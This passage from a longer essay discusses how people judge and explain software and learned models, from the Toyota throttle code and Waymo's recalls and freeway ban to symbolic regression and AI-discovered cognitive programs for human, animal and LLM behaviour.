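Even with the full source code, experts can disagree about what a car's software might have done. After many complaints that Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the US government asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. NASA's engineers spent ten months investigating and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. In 2011, they reported finding no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases, but added that this did not prove such a fault could not occur.

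Plaintiffs suing Toyota then had their own experts study the code. One of them, the embedded software specialist Michael Barr, worked on it with a team for more than a year. In 2013, he testified in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr said that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the software's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the safeguards would not always catch this. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

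People had written this code by hand, in a language both teams knew well. But Barr's team found more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. A reader therefore has to consider the whole program to find out what might affect the throttle. The function that calculates the throttle angle scored over 100 on a standard complexity measure that counts the independent paths through code. Engineers often consider a function untestable if it scores above 50.

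The two teams also had different information. Barr testified that NASA had believed the main chip's memory could correct its own errors, which was not true of this Camry. Someone reading code can easily make such a mistake, because what the code does depends on the machine that runs it.

A corrupted bit leaves no trace after the engine is switched off, so Barr had no record of what the software had done in Bookout's car and argued from what it could do. A three-line learned program would be much easier to read than Toyota's code, but in a car it would run alongside other software on the same kind of chip. Barr described a failure in how the computer ran its tasks, which reading the throttle formula would not have revealed.

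### Judging Waymo by its record

Outsiders can count the crashes of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, even though they cannot read its software. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This record is far stronger evidence of safety than ten drives in a simulator.

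But an average over all those miles does not show how the cars behave in unusual situations. Waymo has issued at least five recalls since December 2025, each for a particular kind of mistake. The first concerned cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Another, in 2026, concerned flooded roads.

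In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the company began updating the software on June 16 so that the cars would detect these zones and avoid entering them.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes three cars driving into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to get past police holding back traffic.

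California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20. Both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with new software, but as of November 30 it was still working on a fix for the first.

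Waymo says none of the 11 closed-lane incidents led to a collision or injury, so they would not appear in its count of injury crashes. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so the incidents were also rare, at roughly one per 260,000 rides, though only some rides use freeways. A regulator who looked only at injury crashes would not have discovered the problem until a car injured someone, such as a construction worker.

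The public record shows that the behaviour recurred after the June update, but not why. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation from June that the software had wrongly given priority to other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in planning and the second a fault in perception, so they need different repairs. With a readable planner and a log of the perception system's output, an outside investigator could determine whether planning, perception or both failed in each of the 11 incidents. Waymo's engineers can probably do this already with their own tools, but the public cannot check their result.

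For now, the remedy for closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways. This readable, one-line rule works whatever the cause of the fault, and anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a California freeway can tell that it has broken the rule. But the rule also takes away a useful service, even on the many freeways with no closed lanes, because nobody outside the company can verify a narrower restriction.

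### What regulators ask for

US recall rules require a manufacturer to describe the defect, the safety risk and the events that led to the recall. For example, the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) includes an April 20 incident in which an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. These filings are public, so outsiders know that Waymo had described and tried to fix the construction-zone problem months before the ban.

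In 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The reports include a written account of what happened, which a company can ask the agency to keep confidential.

Under California's new rules, police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for its traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The company must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Because the company can be cited for a violation even if nobody can explain it, it has a reason to find the cause.

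Other rules require data recorders. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, requires a record of when the system was switched on or off and when it signalled the driver to take over. This record helps determine whether the driver or the system was in control, but it would not show whether the perception software had detected a pedestrian. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and find out what went wrong, without assigning blame.

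The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act does not help someone hit by a driverless car, because the Act leaves vehicles largely to separate safety rules.

None of these rules requires a car's planner to be readable. A more modest requirement would have companies record the perception system's output, the planner's chosen action and the software version, and keep that version so investigators can rerun it. Uber's log of the Tempe crash already held much of this information. The requirement would work whether or not the planner is readable. With a readable planner, investigators could also check the choice by hand and see what the same planning rule would do in other cars.

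## Learned formulas and programs in the natural sciences

Scientists test general claims about how the world works, whereas a crash investigator tries to explain what one car did. Other scientists must be able to examine such a claim, derive new consequences from it and show that it is wrong if it is. Astronomers have done all of this with Newton's law of gravitation. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used the law to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859, he reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the law predicts, a difference of about 43 arcseconds a century by modern figures. Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915.

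A neural network could also have predicted the planets' positions accurately. But if its predictions for Mercury had been slightly wrong, nobody could have told whether the error came from the physics or from the training.

### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Symbolic regression stores each candidate formula as an expression tree. The tree for 9.64 × angle has a multiplication sign at the top and two branches, one ending in the number 9.64 and the other in the angle. The usual search is evolutionary:

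1. A person chooses the inputs and the permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine.
2. The software generates a collection of small random trees.
3. It adjusts the constants in each tree until the formula's error on the data is as small as possible.
4. It records each formula's error and its length, usually the number of symbols in the tree.
5. It copies the better formulas with changes. A mutation might swap one operation for another, or add or delete a branch. A crossover exchanges branches between two trees.
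6. It returns to step 3 with the new formulas, and keeps the most accurate formula of each length.

The result is a list of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and a person still has to choose one. PySR, a widely used open-source program, helps by scoring each formula on how much it reduces the error per added symbol, compared with the next shorter formula. A long formula that fits only slightly better gets a low score.

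Suppose a student measures how strongly gravity pulls a pendulum back towards its lowest point, at three small angles. The angles are in radians and the pull is in metres per second squared. The table shows two formulas with their constants fitted to her measurements.

| Angle | Measured | 9.64 × angle | 9.76 × sin(angle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
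| 1.5 | not measured | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| 3.0 | not measured | 28.9 | 1.4 |

Both formulas match the data to the last digit she recorded. The left-hand one is shorter, with three symbols instead of four, and its total squared error before rounding is slightly smaller, so the search will rank it higher. But it is wrong, and when the pendulum is almost upside down, at 3 radians, it gives about 20 times the true pull.

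A physicist can reject the shorter formula without another measurement, because the pull can never exceed gravity itself, about 9.8 m/s², and the formula passes that value at just over 1 radian. This is a benefit of having a formula to read, but only for readers who already know that limit. Other readers would have to measure at larger angles.

### Newton's law from solar-system data

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tested whether a computer could find the law of gravitation from the movements of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They first trained a neural network and then looked for a formula inside it, because training a network is much faster than searching for the formula directly. The number of possible formulas grows too quickly with length for a direct search. Ten symbols can form ten billion different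 strings of length ten.

The network calculates the interaction between two bodies at a time, using the distance and direction between them and one adjustable number for each body. The software adds up all the interactions on a body, divides the total by that body's number and compares the result with the body's acceleration. Training on 30 years of data adjusted the network's weights and the bodies' numbers together.

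Lemos and colleagues then gave PySR 500 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The best formula it found was Newton's, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' numbers divided by the square of the distance. When they refitted the numbers using this formula, they got almost exactly the true masses relative to the Sun's. The formula also predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network did. A distilled program is usually less accurate than its network, but this network was only a rough approximation of a simple law.

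Lemos and colleagues supplied much of the physics themselves. The division by each body's number is Newton's second law, which is why the numbers can be read as masses. They also required the network to give the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite interactions, which is Newton's third law. They assumed that only relative positions matter, rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and gave PySR the distance as a ready-made input. They acknowledge these assumptions and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some.

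The data also contained physics, because they came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates positions from equations of motion that already include gravity and that astronomers have fitted to observations. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a law and the hidden masses from motion that obeys the law, which is a much easier starting point than Kepler and Newton had.

An earlier version of the method also produced a previously unknown formula. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the formula uses the mass of nearby cosmic structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is. It came from a detailed simulation, so astronomers would still need to test it against observations.

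### Formulas a language model may remember

LLMs can also propose formulas, drawing on what they learned in training about which ones scientists tend to use. They are hard to test because the standard problems come from physics textbooks that were also in their training data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a small LLM attempt 100 such problems. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

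Their benchmark is designed to prevent this in two ways. For 111 problems, they took a known equation and solved it for a different variable, such as the distance in the law of gravitation, given the force and the masses. They dropped any problem that an LLM could answer without data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the equation for a chemical reaction's rate might combine a common textbook term, proportional to the square of a concentration A, with an invented term such as A²/(1 + βA⁴).

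The best results in 2025 were 31.5 per cent on the rearranged equations and 28.1 per cent on those with invented terms. Those systems used LLMs no stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so the scores are far out of date as a measure of current LLMs. Researchers still use the problems, for example in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) and *A-SR* (2026). According to *A-SR*, the benchmark reduces but does not remove the risk that an LLM recalls the equation, since a rearranged equation keeps recognisable parts and the problem description gives hints. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence of discovery than a new formula that holds up in an experiment.

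In an older result, GPT-4o-mini saw no data when it proposed formulas for the 36 chemistry problems with invented terms. Five of the formulas came within 10 per cent of the right value at every test point, but none of the 36 had the right form, so a chemist who checked only the predictions would have accepted five wrong formulas.

### Programs for human and animal behaviour

In *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science* (2022), Jennifer Sun and colleagues argued for using neurosymbolic programs to study animal behaviour. Biologists label long videos frame by frame, marking behaviours such as two mice sniffing each other. A program that learns from these labels, such as the mouse program in Chaudhuri's survey, saves them work and also gives an explicit definition of sniffing. Two laboratories that disagree can compare their definitions. However, the program only identifies which frames count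 as sniffing and doesn't explain why mice sniff.

Later programs model the animal's decisions. In a bandit task, a person or animal chooses repeatedly among a few options and learns from the rewards. The program has to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch to write such programs for three species. For each species, the programs predicted behaviour better than the best model that experts had written by hand. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version with rats only, found that a simple neural network did significantly better than the programs, so the rats' choices evidently contained patterns that the programs had missed.

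Later programs from much of the same group have closed the gap. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve in two stages to find programs that predict choices in five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. The first stage rewards only fit, measured by the average probability that a program gives to the choices the subjects made. On this measure, the best programs did about as well overall as recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one choice to the next. The programs were ahead on three datasets and 0.9 percentage points behind on the human one.

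These programs are long and repetitive, with 2.7 times as many lines as the experts' models. The second stage therefore uses the LLM to simplify them, and rejects any program whose fit drops below a set floor. Each floor requires a program to keep a given share of the best program's improvement over the experts' model. The table shows the change in Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard code is to understand.

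| Share of the improvement to keep | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How the researchers found the code |
|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 100% | Lengthy, redundant and complex |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

The programs in the last row were even simpler than the experts' own models. So a program that a specialist can read on one page can achieve at least half of the improvement, but the last tenth or so requires code that its discoverers could not fully follow. The discoverers judged readability themselves and did not test other readers.

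Halstead effort is a crude guide, since it depends only on counts of the operations and quantities in the code. The correct pendulum formula scores more than three times as high as the wrong one, though a physicist would find both easy. The measure also ignores names and comments. Kasenberg and colleagues had another LLM rewrite the simplified programs for readability, and checked on random inputs that the rewritten programs behaved the same way.

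### A prediction from a program

The human data came from people who chose among four keys and earned between 1 and 100 points each time. In the standard theory, each new reward moves the chosen key's estimated value part of the way towards that reward, so older rewards still count. In the simplified programs, the latest reward replaces the chosen key's old value, and the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent rewards.

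Suppose two keys, A and B, both start with a value of 50. Someone presses A twice, and the second press earns 60. The table shows the resulting values for two possible rewards from the first press. To simplify the arithmetic, the standard rule here moves a value halfway to each new reward, and the discovered rule moves B's value only once, halfway to the average of the two rewards.

| First reward | Standard rule | Discovered rule |
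|---|---|---|
| 80 | A = 62.5, B = 50 | A = 60, B = 60 |
| 40 | A = 52.5, B = 50 | A = 60, B = 50 |

A better first reward makes A more attractive under the standard rule, but under the discovered rule it makes B more attractive, so the person is more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues confirmed this odd prediction when they went back to the data. They also confirmed a prediction from two of the programs that after a long run of presses on one key, a single press of a different key erases the habit, and the longer the run was, the less likely people are to return to the first key.

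The researchers initially misread the first of these rules because its code looked like the standard rule. They did not discover that simple replacement worked as well until they used software to remove parts of the programs one at a time. The explicit code still helped greatly, because they could use it to predict what people would do and design a test. But the test used existing data, and Kasenberg and colleagues stress that the programs are candidate hypotheses that may not match what the brain does. They propose looking for the programs' variables in recordings of brain activity, and disturbing particular brain regions to see whether behaviour changes as a similarly altered program predicts.

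### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used data from 411 people, who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with exploitable habits, and had four LLMs play the same bots. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they detected the bots' habits sooner.

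AlphaEvolve then wrote programs to predict each player's next move. The programs fitted people and the weakest LLM, GPT OSS 120B, as well as a recurrent neural network did, and fitted the other three LLMs better. Many programs fitted each player almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues studied the simplest one whose fit was within 0.005 of the best.

The programs differ in how they track the opponent. The one for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. Those for the two Gemini models keep nine counts of which move follows which, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses 27 numbers. One of the bots usually plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation. The three counts don't help against it because all the moves are equally common, but the nine counts soon show that paper follows rock. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger LLMs probably win more because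 they keep a more detailed model of their opponent.

The same code contains another possible explanation. The program for people also stores how well each of its own moves has scored after every combination of previous moves, which is enough to beat the rotating bot eventually. But it updates only the move it played, whereas the Gemini programs also calculate what the other two moves would have scored, and that alone would make them learn faster. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding one feature at a time to the program for people.

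Wang and colleagues do not claim that the programs show how people or LLMs make decisions. They suggest looking for the programs' variables inside the LLMs, which should be easier than looking for them in a brain. They also fitted one set of numbers to all the people together, which can produce an average that describes no individual. For example, if half the players always repeated a move after winning and the other half always changed it, the best program for the whole group would give repeating a probability of 50 per cent.

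### From a short formula to understanding

Even unlimited data on choices may not be enough to distinguish two theories. For example, one program for a rat might store separate values for the left and right ports and compare them, while another might store only the difference. If both values fade at the same rate, the two programs always make the same predictions, although they describe different memories. Kasenberg and colleagues could tell such programs apart in their rat data because the value of the option the rat had not chosen faded differently from that of the chosen one.

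Variable names can make a program seem better understood than it is. An LLM trained on the psychology literature will label a number "learning rate" whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to it. In the work on gravitation, Lemos and colleagues had a better reason to call their numbers masses, because they had built Newton's second law into the network and could compare the results with known values.

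Even a short formula that makes successful predictions can turn out to be a coincidence. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised this rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The Titius-Bode formula, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n, gives the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units. With n from 0 to 5, it gives 0.7 for Venus, 1.0 for Earth, 1.6 for Mars, 2.8 for a gap where no planet was known, 5.2 for Jupiter and 10.0 for Saturn. The actual distances of these five planets were close to these values. Uranus, discovered in 1781, was at 19.2, against a prediction of 19.6, and in 1801 an astronomer found Ceres in the gap. But Neptune, discovered later, was at 30.1, against a prediction of 38.8. Anyone can read this formula, but astronomers have never agreed on why it should be true. Newton's law of gravitation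 is harder to use, but it also applies to falling apples and the tides, so it had already passed many other tests.

A formula can also predict accurately without describing causes, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia project. Scientists usually check for this by intervening, or at least by testing the formula under conditions it was not fitted to.

Some learned models of behaviour have passed such tests. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* describes formulas extracted from networks trained on one task, in which people decided how much information to gather. The formulas also predicted the choices of 89 people in a bandit task better than a standard formula for how people explore. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), LLMs proposed rival theories as programs, designed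 experiments to distinguish them and ran those experiments on people. The system found that as a cue's value grows, each further increase affects people's choices less. The researchers then confirmed this in a preregistered study with new participants. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, though it supports the pattern more than any particular program that produces it.

### What opaque networks add

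Scientists also make progress with models that nobody can read. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's network was among the best at predicting where hurricanes would go. People on a threatened coast benefit more from a more accurate warning than from a readable equation. Meteorologists already had the equations for air and heat, so a lack of readable theory was not holding them back.

Anybody can check a forecast a few days later. Laboratories can likewise experimentally test any of the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts, and King notes that its database covers more than 200 million proteins. Scientists can therefore test these networks' predictions even though the networks provide no general law to examine. When a forecast fails, however, meteorologists cannot trace the error to a particular assumption the way Le Verrier's successors did with Mercury.

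Researchers can also use networks to see how much a theory leaves unexplained. Psychologists knew that better models of learning were possible because networks predicted choices more accurately than the handwritten models did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* extends this to much of psychology with Centaur, a large language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts new participants' behavior better than existing cognitive models do, even in some kinds of task not in its training data. In a case study, its developers used it to guide them in building a theory.

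Some networks may also be small enough to study directly. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four units often predicted people's and animals' choices better than classical cognitive models. Because these networks have so few units, researchers can plot how each reward changes a network's state and read the strategy from the plot, without turning the network into code.
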